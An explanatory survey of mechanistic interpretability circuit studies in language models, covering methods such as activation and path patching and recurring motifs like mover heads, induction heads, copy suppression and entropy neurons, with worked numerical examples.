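# Recurring patterns in circuit studies of language models and the general lessons drawn from them

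## What a circuit case study is and which behaviours have been studied

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its behaviour comes from millions or billions of numerical weights that training adjusts, and nobody writes down the rules it follows. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover these rules by examining and altering the network's internal computation.

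Language models are too large to explain all at once, so researchers usually study one narrow behaviour at a time, such as picking the right name in a sentence. A *circuit* is a subset of a model's parts and connections that, according to the researchers, produces one behaviour. A *circuit case study* finds the circuit for one behaviour and explains what each part does. Since 2021, these studies have found some of the same patterns of computation, called *motifs*, in several different circuits.

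### The parts of a transformer

The models in these studies are transformers that generate text from left to right. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The parts of each layer take their input from these vectors and add their output back to them. The running sum at each token position is called the *residual stream*.

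Two kinds of component do the adding. An *attention head* moves information from one token position to another, and it has two parts with separate jobs. The query-key part chooses where to look: it compares a vector computed at the current position (the query) with a vector computed at each position up to and including it (the keys), and turns the matches into weights that sum to one. The output-value part determines what the head copies from those positions. In the notation that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use, a head adds the following to the residual stream at position i:

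Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · xⱼ · W_OV

Here aᵢⱼ is the weight that the head at position i gives to position j, xⱼ is the residual stream at position j, and W_OV is the head's fixed output-value matrix. When aᵢⱼ is large, researchers say the head *attends* to token j.

The second kind of component, the *MLP block*, works on one position at a time, so a head must first bring in any information the block needs from other positions. The block multiplies the residual stream by one matrix, passes each resulting number through a non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

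After the last layer, the model multiplies the final residual stream by an "unembedding" matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score, the *logit*. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. Because the residual stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum, with one contribution from each component (apart from a rescaling step just before the end, which analysts usually treat as fixed). Researchers can therefore calculate how much each component adds directly to a token's score. Many early case studies used GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers, each containing 12 heads and one MLP block. Researchers number its heads by layer and position from zero, so head 9.6 is the seventh head of the tenth layer.

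### From a behaviour to a circuit

The best-known case study, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), examines *indirect object identification*, or IOI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Most other studies use much the same method.

**Choosing a behaviour and a measure.** Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. For each prompt they measured the *logit difference*, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Anything that raises both logits equally, such as a general tendency to expect a name after "to", cancels out. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one, and it scored the right name higher on 99.3%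 of prompts.

Each ordinary ("clean") prompt in a circuit study needs a "corrupted" partner that keeps the rest of the sentence but removes the information of interest. For indirect object identification (IOI), Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, changed the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. The choice of corrupted prompt limits what the experiment can find, because parts of the model that behave identically on both prompts will look irrelevant, even if the model could not complete the sentence without them.

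To test a component, researchers can ablate or patch it. In *ablation*, they replace the component's output with something uninformative and measure the change in the logit difference. Zero is the simplest replacement, but later components may depend on the output's usual average value, and Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results. They instead used averages over sentences with three unrelated names. An averaged head still adds whatever those sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name stands at that position, but not information about which name it was.

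*Activation patching* copies a component's output from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Copying from the corrupted run into the clean one shows which components the behaviour depends on, and copying the other way shows which components can restore it. *Path patching* restricts the change to one route through the network. An early head may act on the logits directly, or only by changing the input of a later head, and activation patching does not separate the two effects. Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the logits, finding first the heads that act on them directly, then the heads that feed those, and so on towards the input.

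To identify each component's role, researchers examine which tokens an attention head attends to and which words its output favours, then design a test for the suspected role. Ferrando and colleagues list this step's reliance on human judgement among the method's limitations, along with the labour of designing the prompts.

Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour survives. Wang and colleagues added two stricter tests. *Minimality* requires that every head in the circuit makes a difference in some condition. *Completeness* requires that the circuit and the full model still behave alike when the same heads are removed from both. Their circuit did well on completeness when they removed heads at random or one class at a time. However, an automated search for damaging sets of heads found some whose removal left the logit differences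 of the circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart, compared with an original logit difference of 3.56. The model therefore has ways of doing the task that the circuit lacks.

### Measuring faithfulness

*Faithfulness* is how much of the full model's performance a circuit keeps when everything outside it is ablated. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use a normalised version:

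faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the chosen measure averaged over the prompts, C is the circuit, M is the whole model, and ∅ is the empty circuit, meaning the model with every component ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model, and 0 means that it does no better than the fully ablated model.

On IOI, for example, the full model scores 3.56 and the circuit of Wang and colleagues scores 0.46 less, so m(M) = 3.56 and m(C) = 3.10. If we assume for illustration that the empty circuit scores 0.56, faithfulness is (3.10 − 0.56) / (3.56 − 0.56) = 2.54 / 3.00, or about 0.85. If the empty circuit scored 2.06 instead, the same circuit's faithfulness would be 1.04 / 1.50, or about 0.69, because the ablated model would already account for much of the full model's score.

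Wang and colleagues reported 87%, which is 3.10 / 3.56 with no baseline subtracted. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov also normalise, but they use the model's score on corrupted prompts as their baseline. Percentages from different papers are therefore not directly comparable. A score can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer.

### Automated search

Testing connections by hand is slow, as GPT-2 small has 32,491 of them when heads and MLP blocks are the units. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts at the output and moves back towards the input, replacing one connection at a time with its value from the corrupted prompt. If the model's predictions shift by less than a set threshold, ACDC removes the connection permanently.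 ACDC still needs a run of the model for every connection, and its results depended heavily on which corrupted prompts the researchers chose. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) describes *edge attribution patching*, which needs far less compute. It estimates the effect of every connection from two forward passes and one backward pass, by multiplying the difference between the connection's clean and corrupted values by a gradient, the rate at which the model's score changes with that input. The estimate fails where the gradient is close to zero even though a large change would matter. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov addressed this with *EAP-IG* (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), which averages the gradient over several blends of the corrupted and clean prompts; five were enough. Its circuits were at least as faithful as those of the simpler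 method on their six tasks, though circuits found by actually replacing the values were sometimes more faithful than both.

### The IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. It finds the names, discards the repeated one and outputs the other. *Duplicate token heads* act at the second "John", attend to the first, and record that the name has occurred before and where. *Previous token heads* and *induction heads* together supply the same information by another route. *S-inhibition heads* (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10; the S is for "subject") carry it to the end of the sentence, where it lowers the attention that the *name mover heads* pay to "John". The name mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) attend to "Mary" and copy it into the prediction. *Negative name mover heads* (10.7 and 11.10) lower the score of the name they attend to. Eight *backup name mover heads* take over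 the copying when the name movers are ablated. The account leaves out the MLP blocks, although GPT-2 small could no longer do the task when Wang and colleagues knocked out all of the MLP blocks after the first layer.

Researchers still use IOI as a test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because the answer is a single token, the template varies in controlled ways, and there is earlier work to compare with.

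### The best-known studies

Before the IOI study, Anthropic researchers had found induction heads in two-layer models without MLP blocks, and Olsson, Elhage and colleagues had tracked them through the training of 34 transformers (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022). An induction head continues a sequence that has occurred before. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the score of "sat". It relies on a previous token head in an earlier layer, which writes into each position which token came just before it. The position of the first "sat" therefore carries the information "preceded by cat". At the second "cat", the induction head's query matches that information, so the head attends to "sat" and copies it.

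Olsson and colleagues defined an induction head as an attention head that, on repeated sequences of random tokens, attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying). They argued that such heads account for most in-context learning, meaning the improvement in a model's predictions as a text gets longer. They supported this claim with ablations in small models without MLP blocks, but their evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

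*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) studied sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any number above 32 is a sensible continuation. The score was the probability on valid years minus the probability on invalid ones. GPT-2 small scored 81.7%, and the circuit alone scored 72.7%. When the researchers corrupted the circuit and left the rest of the model intact, the score fell to −36.6%.

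In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) applied circuit analysis to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. They studied how the model gets from knowing the text of the correct answer to choosing its letter in a multiple-choice test. They could not use the 7-billion-parameter version because it chose the right letter only 26% of the time, which is about chance, compared with 68% for the large one. Patching and related methods worked at this size. The researchers explained the key heads as picking out the Nth item of a list, but this explanation held only partly when they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters.

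The other two commonly studied behaviours are completing docstrings and recalling facts. *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* examined how a model predicts argument names in a function's documentation. For factual recall, such as naming an athlete's sport, *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) traced the order of the model's steps, and *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) classified the attention heads that extract the answer.

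| Behaviour | Model | Finding | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a repeated sequence (induction) | 34 transformers of various sizes | A pair of heads in different layers finds the earlier occurrence and copies what followed | Olsson and colleagues |
| Indirect object identification | GPT-2 small | 26 heads detect the repeated name and copy the other one | Wang and colleagues |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | Heads carry the start year to the end of the sentence; MLP blocks 8 to 11 raise later years | Hanna and colleagues |
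| Docstring completion | 4-layer model without MLP blocks | Heads compose over three levels; the circuit recovers at most half of the performance | *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* |
| Multiple choice | Chinchilla 70B | 32 heads and 13 MLP blocks supply 80% of the positive direct effect; some heads copy the correct letter | Lieberum and colleagues |
| Factual recall | GPT-style models | Early MLP blocks add attributes at the subject's position; later heads extract one | *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* |
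| Factual recall | GPT-style models | Some heads respond to the subject, some to the relation and some to both, and their contributions add up | *Summing Up the Facts* |

### Three meanings of "the same motif"

Papers that report "the same" mechanism in two places may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

**Component reuse** means that the same head or MLP block contributes to several tasks in one model. To show it, researchers have to intervene on the component in each task, find that this does more damage than intervening on randomly chosen components in the same layers, and confirm that the component plays the same role each time. The role can differ between tasks. Induction heads normally copy a token into the prediction, but in the IOI circuit later heads use their output as a pointer to the first "John". Counting the components that two circuits share is also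 not enough to show reuse. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov found that circuits from two search methods could both overlap heavily with a circuit found by causal interventions and still differ in faithfulness.

**Shared function** means that different components, often in different models, do the same job. Head 9.6 of GPT-2 small has no counterpart by number in another model, so a claim of shared function needs a definition that applies to any head, such as the random-token test for induction. Successor heads, for example, map a token in an ordered series to the next one (Monday to Tuesday), and *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) cites earlier work that found them in multiple large language models. Passing such a test does not show that a head matters for a given task, so researchers also need to ablate the head on that task. *Pattern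 Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compares models with about a billion parameters and reports that both the heads behind IOI and the type of attention pattern that carries the causal signal differ from model to model.

**Shared wiring** means that the same functions feed one another in the same arrangement, whichever components perform them. Finding all the functions in a model does not establish this, because a model could contain duplicate token heads and name movers with nothing passing between them. Establishing it requires intervening on the connections, for example by path patching. Another method is to patch an early component while holding a later one at its original value, which tests whether the effect passes through the later one.

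*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studies three models with three to four billion parameters: Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The prompts contained example sentences with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", followed by a new sentence for the model to label. In Qwen3-4B, about twenty heads write the class of each example sentence into the label after it. About ninety later heads match the new sentence's class against those records and copy the fitting label, and about two dozen others lower the score of the most recent label. Gao and Gao found the same computation in all three models, though different heads carry it out in each. Knocking out six of the named writing heads did no more harm than knocking out six random heads from the same layers, so the circuit connects groups of heads, and it would be hard to argue for component reuse from any single writing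 head.

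## Attention heads that copy information to where it is needed

The label-copying heads in Gao and Gao's circuit have counterparts in the circuits for induction, IOI and multiple choice. In all four, heads at the end of the text attend to an earlier token and raise that token's score as the next word. A *mover head* is an attention head that does this, and the term extends the "name movers" of the IOI circuit. To count as a mover, a head has to pass two tests, one for each of its parts:

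- Its query-key part selects the source. On prompts for the task, the head attends mainly to the token that holds the answer.
- Its output-value part copies. Whichever token the head attends to, it raises that token's own score.

### Testing whether a head copies

Wang and colleagues tested where the name mover heads in GPT-2 small attend and how their output affects the logits. On indirect object identification (IOI) sentences, these heads put 0.59 of their attention on the correct name on average. The more a head attended to a name, the more its output raised that name's logit (the correlation was above 0.81).

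That correlation covers only what the heads do on IOI sentences. To find out whether they copy names generally, Wang and colleagues calculated a *copy score* from each head's weights:

1. Take the residual stream at the position of a name, just after the first MLP block.
2. Multiply it by the head's output-value matrix. The result is what the head would write if it gave that position all of its attention.
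3. Convert the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary, using the unembedding matrix and the final rescaling step.
4. Check whether the name is among the five highest-scoring tokens.

The copy score is the share of samples that pass the last step. Over 1,000 samples, all three name movers scored above 95%, while an average head scored below 20%. The calculation doesn't use the head's actual attention weights, so a head could have a perfect copy score and still attend to the wrong name.

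Ferrando and colleagues describe a version that covers the whole vocabulary. Multiplying the embedding matrix, the head's output-value matrix and the unembedding matrix (W_E · W_OV · W_U) gives a table with one row and one column per token. Each entry is how much full attention to the row's token changes the score of the column's token. In a copying head, the diagonal entries, where row and column are the same token, are large and positive.

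Neither calculation shows that the model relies on the copied name. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) adds a causal test for heads that push the prediction towards the repeated name, which is the wrong answer in IOI. It replaces only the value vector that a head reads at the name's first mention, using the value from a prompt with a different name there. These heads' contribution followed the substituted name, whereas a head that favoured whichever name was repeated would have been unaffected. The study treats scores calculated from weights as supporting evidence only, because a head's output can look like copying when something else in that output drives the behaviour.

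A head may also copy only part of the information about a name. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) breaks the weights of GPT-2 small's heads into smaller components. On a sentence whose answer was "Mary", one component of name mover 9.6 mainly suppressed a feature for "the next token is a male name" and also promoted a feature for female names. That would help the model choose Mary over John, but not over Anna.

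### Movers and the heads that supply positions

Three other types of head also move information between tokens, and they are easy to confuse with movers.

| Type of head | Attends from | Attends to | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | The end of the sentence | The answer ("Mary") | The token, as a higher score in the prediction |
| Previous-token | Any token | The token just before it | That token's identity, which later heads use to find this position |
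| Duplicate-token | The second "John" | The first "John" | The fact that the name is repeated, and where it first stood |
| Induction | The second "cat" | The token after the first "cat" ("sat") | Usually the token, as a higher score; in IOI, a position |

A previous-token head copies a token's identity to the next position, where later heads use the copy as a key. In "The cat sat", it copies "cat" to the position of "sat", where raising the score of "cat" as the next word would not help.

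Duplicate-token heads mainly pass on a position. Wang and colleagues patched the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs from sentences with different position information. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads, which depend on this information. When they instead used sentences with a different repeated name in the same position, the effect was less than 8% as large. They did not check the duplicate-token heads' weights to confirm that these heads copy positions.

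The induction head, the second half of an induction circuit, meets the definition of a mover because it attends to "sat" and raises that token's score. It always selects its source by the same rule (find the token that followed this one last time), so researchers can test it on random tokens, whereas a name mover's choice of source depends on what the S-inhibition heads have written at the end of the sentence.

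### The two parts in numbers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a single mover head acts at the final "to" of the IOI sentence about Mary and John. The head puts 0.60 of its attention on "Mary", 0.10 on the two occurrences of "John" together, and the remaining 0.30 on words that do not affect either name's logit. Full attention to a name would raise that name's logit by 5 and the other name's by 0.5, since copying any name makes names in general a little more likely.

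- Mary's score changes by 0.60 × 5 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 3.05.
- John's score changes by 0.10 × 5 + 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.80.

The head therefore adds 2.25 to the logit difference. If nothing else separated the names, the odds would be about 9.5 to 1 in favour of Mary. The same result comes from multiplying two differences:

(0.60 − 0.10) × (5 − 0.5) = 0.50 × 4.5 = 2.25

The first bracket depends only on attention, and the second only on the output-value matrix. Suppose the S-inhibition heads stop working, and the mover's attention becomes 0.30 on "Mary" and 0.40 on "John". The head copies as well as before, but it now adds −0.10 × 4.5 = −0.45, which favours John. In a head that copies well, the attention weights determine which name it favours.

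### Movers in larger models

The "correct letter" heads that Lieberum and colleagues found in Chinchilla have the same two parts. At the end of a multiple-choice question, these heads attend to the letter of the right answer and raise its score. Each letter comes before its answer text, and a token cannot attend to later ones, so the letter's position cannot hold information about that text. Other heads, called content gatherers, attend from the final token to the text of the right answer, and their output influences the queries of the correct letter heads.

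Lieberum and colleagues compressed the queries and keys of these heads to three dimensions without changing the effect of their attention patterns. The keys for the four letters sat at the corners of a tetrahedron. When the labels were random capital letters, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the digits 1 to 4, the whole model did badly and the heads hardly attended to the digits, although the information to be copied seemed intact. This informal observation suggests that the heads failed to select what to copy but could still copy it.

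*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) reports that attention heads often move references rather than words. The researchers gave models short stories. In one example, Bob fills one container with beer, Carla fills another with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes the second one contains. In a pattern the paper calls a *lookback*, the model copies a reference, such as "second drink", to two places. One copy (the *address*) sits next to information that may be useful later (the *payload*). The other (the *pointer*) goes to the later token where that information is needed. Attention matches the pointer to the address and brings the payload to the later token. An induction circuit, by contrast, stores its reference only once, at the token after the earlier occurrence.

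Answering the question takes two lookbacks. The first uses the character and the container to retrieve the drink's place in the order, and the second uses that place to retrieve the word. Prakash and colleagues tested this in Llama-3-70B-Instruct on 80 stories that it answered correctly. They replaced the residual stream at the final token with that from another story, which had different drinks and listed the characters and containers in the opposite order. When they patched any layer from 34 to 52, the answer changed from "coffee" to "beer". The answer to the other story was "tea", so the patched vector must have held something like "first drink" rather than a word. After layer 56, the same patch produced "tea" in every case.

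Only the second lookback ends with a mover, because the first retrieves a place in the order, which raises no particular word's score. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) identifies similar heads in vision-language models, which process images as well as text. Sixteen "relay heads" carry a pointer from an earlier token to the final colon. When the researchers blocked these heads' attention to the text, the model kept its answer in 7.8% of cases, compared with 99.8% when they blocked the same number of random heads from the same layers. Relay heads fail the second test for a mover because the pointer they copy is not the answer token.

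Some heads can select a source by many different criteria. In Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Llama-70B read a list of items followed by an instruction such as "find the fruit". A few heads in the middle layers attended from the final token to the items that fitted the instruction. To test whether these *filter heads'* queries encoded the criterion, the researchers inserted the queries from a prompt asking for a fruit into a prompt with a different list that asked for a vehicle. The model then ranked the fruit in the new list highest among the items in 86.3% of cases.

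The researchers found the heads using object categories, but the test also worked for people's professions (83.6%). It worked less well for nationalities (50.4%) and hardly at all for rhyming words (4.1%). Cutting off the attention of 79 filter heads, less than 2% of the model's heads, reduced accuracy on the selection task from 100% to 22.5%, while cutting off 79 random heads left it at 99.6%. Counting the matching items depended much less on filter heads, and accuracy on that task was still 89.8%.

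Filter heads pass the selection test, but it is less clear that they copy. Sen Sharma and colleagues did not calculate a copy score. The heads they found in the item-naming task also worked when the answer was a multiple-choice letter, so these heads must do more than raise the score of the item's own word.

The selection step also changed with the order of the prompt. When the question came before the list, transferring the queries had almost no effect. The model instead seemed to mark each item as matching or not while reading it. When the researchers put the mark on another item, the model chose that item regardless of the question.

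### How models select the source

Long lists of paired items are a harder case. Given "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and the question "What does Tim love?", a model should answer "tea". Earlier work suggested that models find the answer by position: "Tim" is in the fourth clause, so the model retrieves the drink or food from the fourth clause. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found three signals at work:

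- The *positional* signal gives the number of the clause.
- The *lexical* signal gives the word in the question, and the model retrieves whatever that word is paired with.
- The *reflexive* signal is a pointer to the answer itself, which has effect only if that word is present in the text.

To separate the three signals, the researchers used a second prompt: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" They copied the residual stream at its final token into the run on the first prompt, at the layer just before retrieval. The positional signal then indicates the second clause, so it predicts "jam". The lexical signal is "Ann", who loves ale in the first prompt, so it predicts "ale". The reflexive signal points to "pie".

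With 20 groups of items in a list, the positional signal controlled the answer at the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour, and many of the other answers came from nearby clauses. The lexical and reflexive signals mattered more there. The lexical signal dominated when the answer was the last item in its clause, and the reflexive signal dominated when it was the first. In "Tim loves tea", for example, attention cannot carry "tea" back to "Tim", so a model asked who loves tea cannot look for the word "tea" stored at "Tim".

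Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the signals into a formula for the logit of the candidate answer in clause i:

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the clauses that the three signals indicate, and each w is a weight fitted to the model's behaviour. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, whose width σ also depends on i_P and is greatest for the middle clauses. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. In Gemma-2-2b-it, the formula's predictions scored 0.95 on a scale where 1 means that its probabilities are identical to the model's. Using position alone scored 0.44, which was worse than giving every clause the same probability (0.50). The researchers found the same mixture in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, though they tested only two of them on all ten tasks.

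The label "mover" for the heads at the end of this process describes the last step, copying. The label is somewhat useful because a copy score predicts that a head will work for names it has not been tested on. But every term in the formula describes selection, and the formula predicts the model's answers well without describing the copying. Even a full description of the copying would not show which clause the model will choose.

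The copying step can also depend on the tokens between the source and the destination. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, asked Qwen3-8B to repeat a name from a short prompt, and stopped all the tokens between the name and the end of the prompt from attending to the name. The final token could still attend to it directly. Almost half the time, the model gave a different form of the name, such as "George" for "Orwell". In two of the five prompt templates, it often gave a wrong name or none, because the late layers' attention to the right name had fallen sharply. When the researchers restored that attention, almost all the answers referred to the right person again. The tokens in between did not generally store the name, but they had to attend to it for the final token to find it reliably and repeat it exactly.

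Wang and colleagues used the selection step to predict an error the IOI circuit would make. The circuit rules out the repeated name, so they repeated the right name too, by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause. GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name, "John", in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the model did so in 0.4% of cases. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit, and they did not work out exactly how the circuit fails on them.

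## Components that suppress wrong answers

The IOI circuit chooses "Mary" largely by ruling out "John", and several other circuits also contain components that push against a particular word. Researchers call all of these effects suppression, but the term covers three different operations:

- *Inhibition* changes where a later head attends, as the S-inhibition heads do to the name movers.
- *Copy suppression* lowers the score of a token that the model already expects and that appears earlier in the text.
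- *Confidence regulation* brings the scores of all tokens closer together and leaves their order almost unchanged.

### Inhibition through attention

To find the S-inhibition heads, Wang and colleagues focused on the name movers' queries, because "Mary" comes so early in the sentence that the keys at its position probably hold little information about the task. Path patching into the queries alone identified four heads. When they patched all four, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

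The four heads attend mainly to the second "John" (0.51 of their attention on average) and carry two kinds of information from there to the end of the sentence. The *token signal* is the identity of the repeated name, and it makes the movers avoid "John" wherever it stands. The *position signal* is the place of the first "John", and it makes the movers avoid that place whatever name stands there. In an ordinary IOI sentence both signals mark the same word, so Wang and colleagues wrote altered sentences to separate them:

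- Random new names in the same places keep the position signal but make the token signal irrelevant to the original sentence.
- "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" keeps the token signal but reverses the position signal, which now marks the place where "Mary" stands in the original.
- "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" reverses both signals.

The researchers then ran the model on the original sentences, replacing the output of the four heads with their output on the altered ones. Combining the alterations gave six average logit differences:

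| Token signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum approximates all six results, with an average error of 7% of the original logit difference:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 · S_pos + 0.99 · S_tok

Each S is 1 for an original signal and −1 for a reversed one. S_tok, which represents the token signal, is 0 for a random name. The position signal has more than twice the effect of the token signal. When the two conflict, the model prefers "John", even though the token signal marks "John" as the name to avoid.

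Wang and colleagues could not say exactly what the position signal consists of. Lengthening the start of the sentence without changing the distance between the two mentions of "John" barely affected the logit difference (3.56 before, 3.57 after). They concluded that the signal does not depend on absolute position and expected it to be mostly the distance between the two mentions.

A head's attention pattern alone does not show that it inhibits in this way. *Copying Before Suppression* identifies a head in the open model Pythia 160M that puts 0.934 of its attention from the final token on the second mention of the repeated name. S-inhibition heads also attend there, but the Pythia head's output lowers the repeated name's logit directly.

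### Copy suppression

When Wang and colleagues removed the name information carried by the two negative name movers (heads 10.7 and 11.10), the logit difference rose. These heads had a copy score of 98% when the sign of the output-value matrix was reversed, compared with 12% for an average head.

To find out why a model would contain such a head, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text. They illustrate its main job with the phrase "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war":

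1. Earlier components predict "love", a word that is already in the text.
2. At the final "and", head 10.7 responds to this prediction by attending back to "love".
3. The head lowers the score of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

The researchers first sampled from the 5% of web-text predictions on which the head had the greatest effect. In 80% of the sample, all three steps were visible: a token from earlier in the text was among the model's ten most likely predictions, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten whose scores it lowered most. In one example, about Adobe users who "picked easy-to-guess Adobe passwords", the head lowered the score of a second "Adobe" where the right word was "passwords".

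The head's weights also fit the account. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, if the head attended fully to a token, that token's logit would be among the ten it lowers most. To test the attention step, McDougall and colleagues used each token's unembedding vector as the query, which imitates a residual stream that already predicts the token. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the best-matching key was the same token's. GPT-2 small uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, so the head might have been matching any two similar vectors. To check, they used embeddings on both sides, and the match was much weaker.

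To measure how much of the head's behaviour the account explains, they removed everything else. They kept the head's output only from source tokens that were among the 5% most strongly predicted at that point, and replaced the rest with averages. From each remaining source, they kept only the part of the output that lowered the source token's own score. They then calculated:

share explained = 1 − D_stripped / D_ablated

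D is the average KL divergence from the unaltered model's predictions, where KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. D_stripped is D with the stripped-down head, and D_ablated is D when the head's direct effect on the logits is replaced by an average. The share explained was 76.9%, so the stripped-down head changed the predictions 23.1% as much as ablation did by this measure. Among the 1% of predictions that ablating the head damaged most, the share was 88.1%.

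The 76.9% depends on the measure. The stripped-down head preserved 82% of the original head's net effect on loss, but only 45% when McDougall and colleagues counted the size of each change, so that gains and losses could not cancel out. Parts of the same procedure also recovered more than half of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, although none scored as high as head 10.7 on the full test. The score is therefore weaker evidence for copy suppression in particular than it first appears. The account also does not predict exactly when the head will act or how strongly.

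The head also suppresses related forms of a word. When the source token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but was not the most suppressed, the most suppressed token was a variant of it 90% of the time, such as "prison" after "prisons".

Olsson and colleagues found heads that do the opposite of induction. On a repeated sequence, these heads lower the score of the token that came next the first time. McDougall and colleagues explained this behavior as copy suppression. Across several families of models, the heads that did this on random tokens also tended to lower the score of the correct name in IOI. In both cases, other heads first copy a token into the prediction, and the suppressing head then lowers that token's score. Ablating the copying heads therefore also weakens the suppression, which is one cause of self-repair.

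### Neurons that lower confidence

Copy suppression acts on particular tokens. A model can also become less confident by shrinking all the logits at once. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies single neurons that do this. A neuron is one of the numbers that an MLP block computes between its two matrix multiplications. The neurons that shrink the logits are called *entropy neurons*, after the measure of how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the vocabulary. Entropy is low when the model is confident.

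In the last MLP block of GPT-2 small, Stolfo and colleagues looked for neurons with large output weights but nearly the same effect on every token's logit. These neurons are probably useful, because training penalises large weights and would otherwise have shrunk them. Their use isn't obvious, though, because adding an equal amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Entropy neurons act through LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by its standard deviation just before the unembedding. In GPT-2 small, these neurons write almost entirely into about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 directions, which the unembedding matrix maps to almost zero. This makes the residual stream larger with almost no direct effect on the logits. LayerNorm then divides by a larger number, so all the logits shrink together.

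Suppose the two leading tokens have logits of 6 and 3, which means odds of about 20 to 1. If an entropy neuron multiplies the divisor by 1.5, the logits become 4 and 2. The same token still leads, but its odds fall to about 7 to 1.

Stolfo and colleagues tested whether entropy neurons act through LayerNorm by fixing each neuron's activation at its average and measuring the change in the model's loss, once normally and once with the LayerNorm divisor frozen. Freezing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed much of the effect on loss, and in some cases nearly all of it. Case studies that treat the final rescaling as fixed can therefore overlook these neurons. The researchers also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

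Induction heads can activate entropy neurons. When GPT-2 small processed a sequence of 100 tokens twice, its predictions were much more confident the second time. Limiting neuron 11.2378 to its average activation from the first occurrence cut the entropy of the predictions on the second by up to 70%, so the neuron had been reducing the model's confidence. Disabling induction head 5.1 greatly reduced the neuron's activation, and also disabling two more induction heads brought it close to its level during the first occurrence.

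The same study describes *token frequency neurons*, which adjust each token's logit according to how common the token is. They also change the model's confidence, but they favour some tokens over others. Neuron 23.417 in Pythia 410M lowers the logits of common tokens and raises those of rare ones. This makes the model less confident, because on average it overpredicts common tokens.

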